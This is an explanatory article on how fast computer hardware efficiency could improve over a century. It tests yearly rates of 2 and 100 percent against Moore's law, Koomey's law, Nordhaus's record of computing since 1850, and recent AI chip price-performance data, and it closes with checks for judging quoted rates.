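# How fast computer hardware can improve over a century: testing 2 percent and 100 percent a year

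## What a yearly rate adds up to over a century

Each generation of computers delivers more computation for the same money and electricity, and forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how fast that will continue. Forecasters usually express the pace as the percentage by which efficiency rises in a year. A gain of 2 percent a year makes hardware about 7 times as efficient after a century. A gain of 100 percent a year, which means doubling every year, makes it about 10^30 times as efficient. The two results are 29 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, though both rates are familiar over a single year. A savings account might pay 2 percent, and a young company might double its sales.

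### Chips, operations and two kinds of efficiency

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of semiconductor that carries an entire electronic circuit. Manufacturers make chips on thin round slices called wafers, usually of silicon and typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The circuit consists mostly of transistors, electrically controlled switches. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, and enough gates can add or multiply two numbers. Nearly all chips today use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a silicon technology that pairs two opposite kinds of transistor. One of the pair is always off, so significant current flows only during switching.

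For AI the useful output of all this switching is arithmetic. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second. (Chips can store the numbers in 32 bits or in as few as 4, and short numbers take less work, so a fair comparison has to allow for the format.)

Hardware efficiency is the computation a machine delivers per unit of electricity or money. Energy efficiency is measured in operations per joule (FLOP/J), and price-performance in operations per inflation-adjusted dollar. In round numbers, an AI chip might perform 10^15 FLOP/s, draw 1,000 watts and cost $25,000. A watt is a joule per second, so the chip delivers 10^12 FLOP/J. Its price-performance is 4×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, or about 5×10^18 FLOP per dollar over four years at full speed, excluding the cost of electricity.

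Price-performance and energy efficiency often move together, but they can change separately. If a chipmaker cuts its profit margin, price-performance rises but energy efficiency doesn't change. A design that saves power but needs a more expensive factory can raise energy efficiency without raising price-performance.

### Better hardware, more hardware, better software

When people talk about the growth of AI computing, they often mean something much faster than a gain in efficiency. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips, training for longer and using better chips, and only the last of these is a gain in hardware.

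In a separate decomposition, Epoch AI found that the speed of the hardware rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total growth are proportional to their logarithms, so faster chips account for only about a quarter of it.

Even the 1.41 figure measures speed, and a chip can be faster because it is bigger, uses more power or costs more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares two chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The P100 sold for $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 for $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much. The H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. These figures imply that the H100 is roughly a hundred times as fast, so a forecaster who treated that increase as a gain in price-performance would overestimate the gain by a factor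 of six.

Software is another source of growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Its best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Forecasters often multiply the sources of growth together into a single measure called "effective compute". *Transformative AI and Compute*, an earlier forecasting guide, calculates it from the price of computation, the amount spent and algorithmic progress. If software improved tenfold a year and training computation grew fivefold, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year, while the chips themselves improved by some tens of percent.

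Comparing the price of the same computation on different machines can isolate the improvement in hardware. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, from MIT FutureTech, prices a training run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly what a current frontier model takes. On ENIAC, the US Army's electronic computer of 1946, the run would have cost about $9×10^21 in today's dollars. On rented H100s it costs about $105 million, nearly fourteen orders of magnitude less. The estimate favors ENIAC by assuming it ran at full speed around the clock for nine years.

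The distinction between buying more hardware and improving it matters more over a century than over five years, because there is a limit to how much hardware can be bought. MIT FutureTech estimates that if current trends continued, spending on frontier training would exceed world GDP by 2040. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, much more of any further growth in computation has to come from hardware efficiency.

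### The arithmetic of compounding

Write the annual gain as a decimal g, so that 2 percent is 0.02. Three formulas cover nearly everything:

- The total factor after 100 years is F = (1 + g)^100.
- The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- The century average, meaning the constant annual gain that would produce a total factor F over 100 years, is F^(1/100) − 1.

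| Annual gain | Doubling time | Factor after 10 years | Factor after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | about 7 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 | about 130 |
| 16% | 4.7 years | 4.4 | about 3 million |
| 35% | 2.3 years | 20 | about 10^13 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 29 | about 4×10^14 |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 54 | about 2×10^17 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | about 10^30 |

Recent measurements of AI chips show improvement of around 40 to 49 percent a year. The 35 percent and 49 percent rows differ by less than a factor of three after ten years, which a forecaster might tolerate, but by a factor of nearly 20,000 after a hundred.

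The third formula, which people use least, converts a total gain into a yearly average. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that CMOS chips can become at most roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023. If the next century brought exactly that gain, the calculation would start with the base-10 logarithm of 200, which is 2.301. Dividing by 100 years gives 0.02301, and raising 10 to that power gives 1.054, so the average improvement would be 5.4 percent a year. The timing of the gains doesn't affect this average. Chips that improved by 40 percent a year would reach the factor of 200 in 16 years, and if they then stayed the same for 84 years, their century average would still be 5.4 percent.

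Small errors in a yearly rate also compound, and some published figures contain them. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, a column by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, equates a doubling every 18 months with growth of 46 percent a year. That is the continuously compounded rate (ln 2 divided by 1.5), and the actual annual gain is 59 percent. Using 46 percent as the annual gain would understate the total after a century more than 4,000-fold. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips pairs a 40 percent annual gain in energy efficiency with a doubling time of 2.7 years, but a 40 percent annual gain doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of only 29 percent a year. After a century, the totals from these two rates differ about 3,000-fold.

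Measurement error in a yearly rate can greatly change the total over a century. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36 to 66 percent. That interval is respectable for three years of data. Over a hundred years, though, the low end multiplies performance per dollar by about 2×10^13 and the high end by about 10^22.

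### Where 2 percent and 100 percent come from

The 100 percent rate goes back to Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. Moore studied how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one. Packing more onto a chip spreads the cost, but past some point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that this number had been rising at "roughly a factor of two per year" and saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore was "a bit more uncertain" about the longer term.

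Moore's original claim of annual doubling was about components per chip over a decade, not price-performance. In the same article, he made a forecast much closer to price-performance, that by 1970 a component would cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965. A tenfold improvement in five years is 58 percent a year, well short of annual doubling.

The yearly doubling did last the decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) counted sixteen years of doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959, a factor of about 65,000. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so to cleverer circuits and devices. Moore judged that such cleverness was nearly used up and expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. The Computer History Museum's *1965* page adds that the newer data included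 more microprocessors, which were less dense than memories. The factor of 20 from larger chips partly reflects the use of more hardware.

Component counts also measure computation only indirectly. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, extra transistors can be used for memory or more processing cores, which may or may not make a program run faster. The speed of ordinary processors tracked transistor counts fairly well until about 2005, then fell behind.

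The 2 percent rate comes from outside computing. Smil's column in IEEE Spectrum gives 1.5 to 3 percent a year as the usual range for improvement in the technologies that supply food, energy, materials and transport. American corn yields, for instance, have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950. Whole economies grow at a similar rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer.

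Computing power has grown much faster than 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the published version of Jones's essay, which puts a current desktop at about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is about 41 percent a year over some 54 years, a period in which an economy growing 2 percent a year would less than triple.

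Growth rates of 2 percent and 100 percent a year are more useful as test cases than as forecasts for a century of computer hardware. Few people defend either as a forecast, and there is no established debate between the two. To test the 2 percent rate, we have to ask what would turn computing into a mature technology like the steam turbine, and how soon. For 100 percent, the question is what could bring back the pace of the 1960s and then sustain it for a hundred years.

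### A few years at a rate, and a hundred

Rates of 100 percent a year do occur. Epoch AI's price-performance series averages 49 percent a year, but the growth was very uneven: about 6 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation of chips. Within the same three years, a forecaster could have measured a rate close to Moore's original one or close to that of a mature technology, depending on whether they used data from after or before mid-2024.

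Longer runs can mislead too. The speed of intercontinental travel rose from about 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 of 1958, which IEEE Spectrum gives as 5.6 percent a year. Airliners have barely become faster since, so the average for the whole twentieth century was about 3.3 percent, well below what an engineer in 1958 would have extrapolated from nearly six decades of steady growth. In the MIT FutureTech example, the price of computation since ENIAC has fallen at a rate equivalent to a gain of about 49 percent a year for 80 years. That is a far better record than air travel had in 1958, and it makes a fast century easier to believe in. But 49 percent a year gives 57 doublings in a century, well short of the 100 doublings at the upper test rate of 100 percent.

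If chips keep improving at the present rate of 40 percent a year, they will achieve in about six years the sevenfold improvement that 2 percent a year would produce in a century. For 2 percent to be right as the century's average, progress would then have to stop for the rest of the century. A 100 percent average would take longer to rule out. After twenty years at 40 percent, hardware would have completed fewer than 10 of the 100 doublings required, and it would have to improve by about 119 percent a year for the remaining eighty years.

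## Choosing a measure and finding the present rate

Changing only the start and end dates can move the measured progress of recent AI chips from 6 percent a year to about 100 percent. Even for a single pair of chips, the rate can range from 9 to 90 percent a year depending on the measure used. A forecaster therefore has to know what a quoted rate measures before comparing it with the historical record or a physical limit.

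The average price-performance growth of 49 percent a year comes from Epoch AI's series of 24 chips from six designers. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, so a chip that took half of a quarter's spending has half the weight. Epoch counts performance in bit-operations, so one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as four on 4-bit numbers. A dollar bought about 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4×10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch fitted its trend to all twelve quarters and still gave the same rate on its dashboard in November 2026.

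### Dollars or joules

The usual figure for growth in energy efficiency is 40 percent a year, which Rahman (2024) found for leading AI chips in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Nvidia's H100 reached 1.4×10^12 FLOP/J on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's newest widely sold chips have fallen behind that trend. Epoch AI's sales data give each chip's rated power and its speed in H100-equivalents, which match the chips' 8-bit speeds. Dividing speed by power gives the last column below. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.)

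| Chip | Rated power (watts) | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Speed per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 1.26 |
| Google TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 1.71 |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 | 2.33 | 1.70 |

The B300 does two and a half times the work of an H100 and is rated for twice the power. Work per joule therefore rose 26 percent over the two and three-quarter years between the chips' first sales, or 9 percent a year. At 40 percent a year, it would have risen by a factor of 2.5. The B200's gain was larger, at about 19 percent a year, while Google's v7 is no more efficient than its v6e. These comparisons use rated power, which is an upper limit on what a chip draws in use. The table also leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 is much stronger. Even so, two generations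 of chips from two companies suggest that work per joule is improving more slowly than 40 percent a year.

Whole AI supercomputers have also improved by less than 40 percent a year in performance per watt and per dollar. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. That implies gains of about 25 percent a year on both measures.

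### The best chip or the average purchase

The TPU v6e, which appeared in the third quarter of 2024, still had the best price-performance in Epoch's series at the end of 2025. A measure based only on the best chip would therefore show no progress for five quarters, even though the price-performance of the average purchase became 2.2 times as high.

The average moved because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Blackwell went from none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 72 percent a year later. During a switch like this, the average can rise faster than the best chip on sale improves, but not for long, because it can never overtake that chip. The average purchase is the better guide for a forecast of the next three years because it reflects what buyers get, but over a century the pace of new designs matters far more.

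Epoch's earlier series tracked leading chips instead of average purchases, and it gave a lower rate. Rahman (2024) estimated the rate at about 30 percent a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, and Epoch later put it at 37 percent. The earlier series counts each chip once, at its release, however many units Nvidia went on to sell, so it doesn't reflect a rush to buy a new generation. It also divides the price of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server by eight, so its chip prices include a share of the server and networking costs, whereas the newer series prices the chip or module alone.

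The two series also adjust for inflation differently. The earlier one uses a producer price index for the data industry, and the newer one uses consumer prices. The newer series grows 49 percent a year with its adjustment and 45 percent without it, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 15 over a century.

### Purchase price, production cost or rent

Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell their chips to other companies, so Epoch uses their sale prices, which include the designer's profit. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. In the final quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, a module built around the B300. Part of that gap comes from the different ways Epoch measures price. An outside customer would probably have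 had to pay Google more than Google paid its partners.

Price-performance depends partly on sellers' margins, which are large. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips in Epoch's series. Epoch estimated that AI chips cost about $52 billion to produce that year, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. If the two figures cover roughly the same chips, buyers paid nearly four times the cost of production. Competition could in principle remove that margin and make price-performance nearly four times as good without any technical progress. This could happen only once, however, and a fourfold gain spread over a century adds 1.4 percent a year to the average.

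Most users rent chips by the hour, and in 2026 many rents rose. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked posted prices from 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the increase reflects better chips entering the newest group, but rents for individual chips can also jump, so that a dollar rents less computation from the same hardware. In the last week of November, the B200's rent rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

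Even the rent of one chip in one week is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53, which is 29 percent above the transaction price. Rent also depends on the length of the contract, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate indices for terms from on-demand to five years.

Comparing the rents of old and new chips on the same day doesn't measure progress, because owners of old chips have to compete with new ones. They set rents at which both are worth using, which removes most of the difference in computation per dollar. For example, Akash Network quotes median rents for August 2026 of $3.38 an hour for an H100 and $7.98 for a B300. At those rents, a dollar bought only about 7 percent more 8-bit computation on the newer chip. Spread over the time between the two chips, that would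 be 2.5 percent a year, close to the slow test rate of 2 percent. To measure progress in rents, one has to price the same computation at two dates.

### Peak speed or delivered work

Epoch's price-performance series uses peak speeds from manufacturers' specifications, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why with a simple model of a chip running a language model. In this chip model, each step takes as long as the slower of two jobs, arithmetic and moving data from memory. Arithmetic is the bottleneck when the language model reads a prompt, because the chip can process all the tokens (word fragments) at once. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory for each token. Memory is the bottleneck at this stage unless many users share each fetch. Fitted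 to 111 test runs, the chip model implied that chips achieved 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth.

A forecaster who looks only at peak arithmetic can therefore overestimate or underestimate progress. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has one and a half times the 4-bit speed of a rack of GB200s (modules built around the B200) but the same memory bandwidth, so work limited by that bandwidth gains much less than 50 percent. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic as the H100, so a FLOP/s series shows no improvement. But IFP, a US think tank, notes that the H200 has the same logic die with more and better memory, which makes it better at running models.

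*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Useful capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

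Vendors claim much larger gains. In February 2026 Nvidia announced that GB300 racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, the H100's generation, and cut the cost per token by a factor of 35, as IT-Online reported. TechBriefly (2026) breaks the 50 down into a tenfold increase in speed for each user and a fivefold increase in tokens per megawatt. On that account, only the fivefold increase is a gain in energy efficiency, because faster service for each user doesn't mean more computation per joule.

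Independent tests also found large gains. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 delivered up to 65 times the performance of a well-tuned H100 system when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a 20-fold gain for AI agents. SemiWiki, summarizing the SemiAnalysis results, gives a range of 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar, depending on how quickly each user needs an answer.

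Even 9.7 times in under three years is well over 100 percent a year, so the fast test rate has recently been too low for this kind of work. Much of the gain came from linking 72 chips closely enough to act as one machine, whereas Hopper systems linked eight. A large model spread over 72 chips wastes far less time loading weights, but the arithmetic has not become 10 times cheaper. Designers can link more chips, but each further step has to remove some other bottleneck.

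The number of requests a machine handles at once can affect its measured speed as much as its design does. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes two results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. The system produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and about 800 with five, though each user's answer came five times as fast with the lighter load. A vendor could therefore greatly overstate an improvement in total output by comparing a fully loaded new machine with a nearly idle old one.

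Software improvements can look like hardware progress in the same tests. In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), the startup doubleAI tuned the program that serves a DeepSeek model and got three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used alternative, on the same chips. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry-standard set of tests, Nvidia's software changes alone raised performance by up to 1.6 times over the previous round, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). In the same round, Vera Rubin was 95 percent faster than the GB300, but that figure measures speed, not efficiency.

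Prices for AI services reflect hardware improvement even less directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes the fall to market forces and better algorithms as well as hardware.

### Number formats

A circuit that multiplies two whole numbers has to combine every digit of one with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of their length. Shorter numbers also need less memory and take less time to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, and over the past decade chipmakers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4.

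Comparing Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025 shows how much this has contributed. In Epoch's comparison, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years. Epoch counts bit-operations, so its comparison already gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers. If every operation counted equally, the GB300 would be about 150 times as cost-effective, a gain of 74 percent a year. If both chips worked on 16-bit numbers, it would be about 25 times as cost-effective, a gain of 43 percent a year.

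The choice matters even more over a shorter period. The next table compares the H100 with the GB300 over two and three-quarter years, using Epoch's prices and the power ratings above.

| What counts as computation | Gain per dollar | Gain per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations on both chips | 1.9× (27% a year) | 1.3× (9% a year) |
| Bit-operations, each chip at its best | 2.9× (48% a year) | 1.9× (26% a year) |
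| Operations in each chip's shortest format | 5.8× (90% a year) | 3.8× (62% a year) |

None of these six rates is simply wrong. A developer whose model runs well on 4-bit numbers gets 5.8 times as many operations for a dollar, while one who still needs 8 bits gets 1.9 times as many. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps the comparison consistent but leaves out most of what designers have been trying to improve.

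Chips have become faster even when the number format is held fixed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that their speed on 16-bit numbers rose 36 percent a year, and that shorter formats and specialized circuits added to that. The 36 percent figure also measures speed per chip, not efficiency.

Shorter formats can't contribute for much longer, because only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. If each halving doubled the number of operations, the total gain would be a factor of four, which is again worth 1.4 percent a year over a century. If each quadrupled it, as the size of a multiplier suggests, the total gain would be a factor of 16, or 2.8 percent a year. These gains would count only if AI systems still worked well with such coarse numbers, since a 2-bit number can take only four values and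 a 1-bit number two.

### Start and end dates

Growth in Epoch's series varies even more between single years than between its slow and fast periods. The performance the average dollar bought rose about 3 percent from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and about 119 percent from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

Even over the full three years, the result depends on the method of calculation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, while the line fitted through all twelve quarters gives 49 percent. The two-quarter comparison gives too much weight to the first quarter, which was slightly better than the ones that followed because cheaper chips took an unusually large share of a small market.

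A new generation of AI chips arrives roughly every two years, so a three-year window can include either one or two changes of generation. The nine years from the P100 to the GB300 include several, so that comparison is less sensitive to timing, though it uses only two chips. It also gives a rate of 49 percent a year. The match is reassuring, but both figures count bit-operations, so both include some gain from shorter number formats.

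### A working rate, and how to check others

For the next few years, 49 percent a year is a fair estimate for price-performance if users keep moving to the newest chips and the shortest formats. With the format fixed, estimates range from 27 percent for the latest generation to 43 percent since 2016. For energy efficiency, the rate is 40 percent over the longer record but only 9 to 26 percent for Nvidia's latest chips, depending on the format. The fixed-format figures are a better starting rate for longer projections because they leave out the gains from moving to shorter formats, which are nearly exhausted.

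Before accepting anyone else's rate, it is worth making these checks:

- Find the denominator. If the claim is about speed per chip, per rack or per user, it isn't yet about efficiency.
- Ask whose price it is. A sale price, a production cost and an hourly rent can move in different directions in the same year.
- Write down the number format at both ends of the comparison, and recalculate with the shorter one removed.
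- Look for the words "up to". They usually mean one workload at one level of load, so ask for the gain at the speed and load the buyer will actually use.
- Make sure someone has retested the old chip with current software.
- Count the chip generations between the start and end dates, and recalculate after moving each date by a year.
- Set aside anything that can happen only once, such as a cut in margins, before extending the rate over decades.

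## How fast computing has improved since 1850

A forecast for a century needs a longer record than three years of chip sales, and the longest one begins with hand calculation. *The Progress of Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2001), compares 107 devices on one scale, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2001. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) expands the set to 253 devices and revises the results. According to this record, computing improved by roughly 2 percent a year in the century before the Second World War and by more than 30 percent a year over the twentieth century.

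### One scale for clerks and computers

The 2007 scale defines one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Part of the evidence for early machines comes from a 1909 test by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add a list of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine.

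Speed comparisons involving the abacus depend heavily on the operator's skill. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. Nordhaus estimated that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person calculating by hand, while a holder of the lowest Japanese abacus license was only 10 percent faster than hand calculation.

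No single test works for both an abacus and a modern computer, so the scale is a chain of different tests. For machines built before the war it relies mainly on addition, because almost no commercial machine did anything else. To compare early machines with later ones, Nordhaus used a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

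The formula's denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For hand calculation, this is about 16 seconds. The numerator increases with the length of the numbers a machine can handle and how many it can hold in memory. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated on real machines. For later computers, he used benchmarks, which measure how long a machine takes to run a set of programs, such as a chess program or a weather model.

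The cost of computing includes operating costs and the cost of capital. Nordhaus assumed a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Dividing cost by computing power gives the price of a unit of computation.

Errors could accumulate in a chain this long, so Nordhaus compared its two ends directly. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. From those timings, Moravec's formula put the Dell at 4.7×10^11 times the power of hand calculation, compared with 4.1×10^11 in the chained index. The two estimates differ by 15 percent over a range of more than eleven orders of magnitude, though the check covers only arithmetic.

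The early data are much weaker. Published estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. A threefold error spread over 90 years changes the yearly rate by 1.2 percentage points, which is large compared with a rate near 2 percent but small compared with one above 30 percent.

### A slow century and a fast one

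Nordhaus estimated that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the capability of a skilled clerk. A tenfold improvement over a century is 2.3 percent a year, close to the slow test rate of 2 percent.

Cost improved even less than capability. In the 2007 analysis, the price of computation fell by only 0.6 percent a year before 1945, and the margin of error included no fall at all. Few people bought calculators for most of that time. Manufacturers had made only about 700 by 1880, compared with 910,000 by 1920. The arithmometer, the first calculator to sell in any number, was as big as an upright piano and hard to use. Nordhaus gave up on a version of it after an hour without completing an addition.

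The rate of improvement changed during World War II. In the 2007 paper's statistical test, 1944 is the most likely year for the change, though the neighboring years fit almost as well. Engineers were replacing moving parts with electrical pulses, and ENIAC, completed soon afterward, was about a thousand times as fast as machines built from mechanical relays.

Between 1900 and 2001, computing improved by a factor of about 1 trillion relative to consumer prices and 5 trillion relative to wages. This is equivalent to 32 to 34 percent a year. Nearly all of the improvement came after 1940, at an average of 55 percent a year.

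The 2007 paper widened the range for the improvement from hand calculation to 2006 to a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the choice of measure. Speed rose by a factor of 2 trillion, computation per dollar by 7 trillion and computation per hour of wages by 73 trillion. Even over the 156 years from 1850, including the slow period, computation per dollar rose by about 21 percent a year.

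Readers of the two papers could easily think that Nordhaus had lowered the postwar rate, because the later one gives 45 percent a year since 1945. But that paper uses logarithmic rates. To convert one into an ordinary annual gain, raise e to the rate and subtract one, so 0.45 becomes 57 percent. The same conversion gives these rates for each period:

| Period | Annual gain in computation per dollar |
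|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% |

Computing once sustained improvement of more than 100 percent a year for a decade, which is the best historical evidence for the 100 percent test rate. But the decade before it had the slowest improvement since World War II. Computing improved by about 2 percent a year over one full century and by more than 30 percent a year over another, but it has never come close to 100 percent a year over a full century.

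The two centuries overlap from 1900 to 1940, and those years pull down the average of the faster one. A century that starts with ENIAC in 1946 excludes them, and 80 of its years have already passed. MIT FutureTech's prices imply that hardware improved by 49 percent a year over those 80 years. The full century would then average 38 percent a year even if hardware stopped improving today, and only 58 percent if it instead doubled every year until 2046.

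### Moore's law in the longer record

Moore's law covers only part of this history. Computation per dollar had been rising by more than 50 percent a year for two decades before Moore's 1965 article, first with vacuum tubes and then with separately made transistors.

Growth in the number of transistors doesn't fully account for later gains in computing power either. The number on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, or grew 47 percent a year, according to Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law implies. The performance of personal computers doubled about every 18 months from 1975 to 2009, which fits the popular version of Moore's law, though that version isn't Moore's own.

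Progress was regular partly because chip companies scheduled their development to match Moore's law, which Koomey and colleagues therefore describe as in some sense a self-fulfilling prophecy. A schedule can help suppliers and chipmakers coordinate, but it doesn't make transistors easier to shrink, and the industry kept to it by increasing its research effort. The smooth line on the chart is therefore weak evidence that each doubling was as easy as the last.

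### Koomey's law

Energy efficiency has a shorter record, which starts with ENIAC. Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. From 1946 to 2009 this ratio doubled every 1.57 years, or grew 56 percent a year, a trend now called Koomey's law.

The pace varied with the technology. During the vacuum-tube years, energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years, and it rose even faster as transistors replaced tubes. Around 1960, the most efficient computers on the market did about a hundred times as much work per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Progress slowed while manufacturers wired transistors together one by one. The efficiency of personal computers then doubled every 1.52 years on average.

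This rate is very close to Nordhaus's 55 to 57 percent a year for price-performance, but the two results are not independent. Koomey and colleagues measured the power but took most of their performance figures from Nordhaus, so any error in those figures affects both series. The rates are also close because smaller transistors cost less to make and use less power, so for decades price-performance and energy efficiency improved together.

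The trend had already changed by the time the 2011 article appeared. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey (2016) went back to the same data and found that after 2000, efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years, or grown 31 percent a year. New figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. The 2011 article had described a doubling every year and a half as the industry's long-term trend. Its data already included nine years of slower growth, but the more than fifty years of fast growth before them had obscured the change.

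Over a century, efficiency grows by a factor of about 10^19 if it doubles every 1.57 years, but by only about 4×10^11 if it doubles every 2.6 years.

Supercomputers have also fallen behind Koomey's original rate. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the maximum energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, a gain of 35 percent a year. Supercomputer speed doubled faster, every 1.85 years, so the machines must also have drawn more power.

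Koomey argues that efficiency at full load is the wrong measure for most computers, which spend much of their time idle. Between 2008 and 2016, efficiency improved faster in typical use than at full load because designers cut the power that idle machines waste. This helps a laptop far more than an AI chip that runs most of the day, and little more can be saved this way once idle machines use almost no power.

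### Dennard scaling and its end

The slowdown happened because Dennard scaling ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter, and the industry followed their method for about 30 years.

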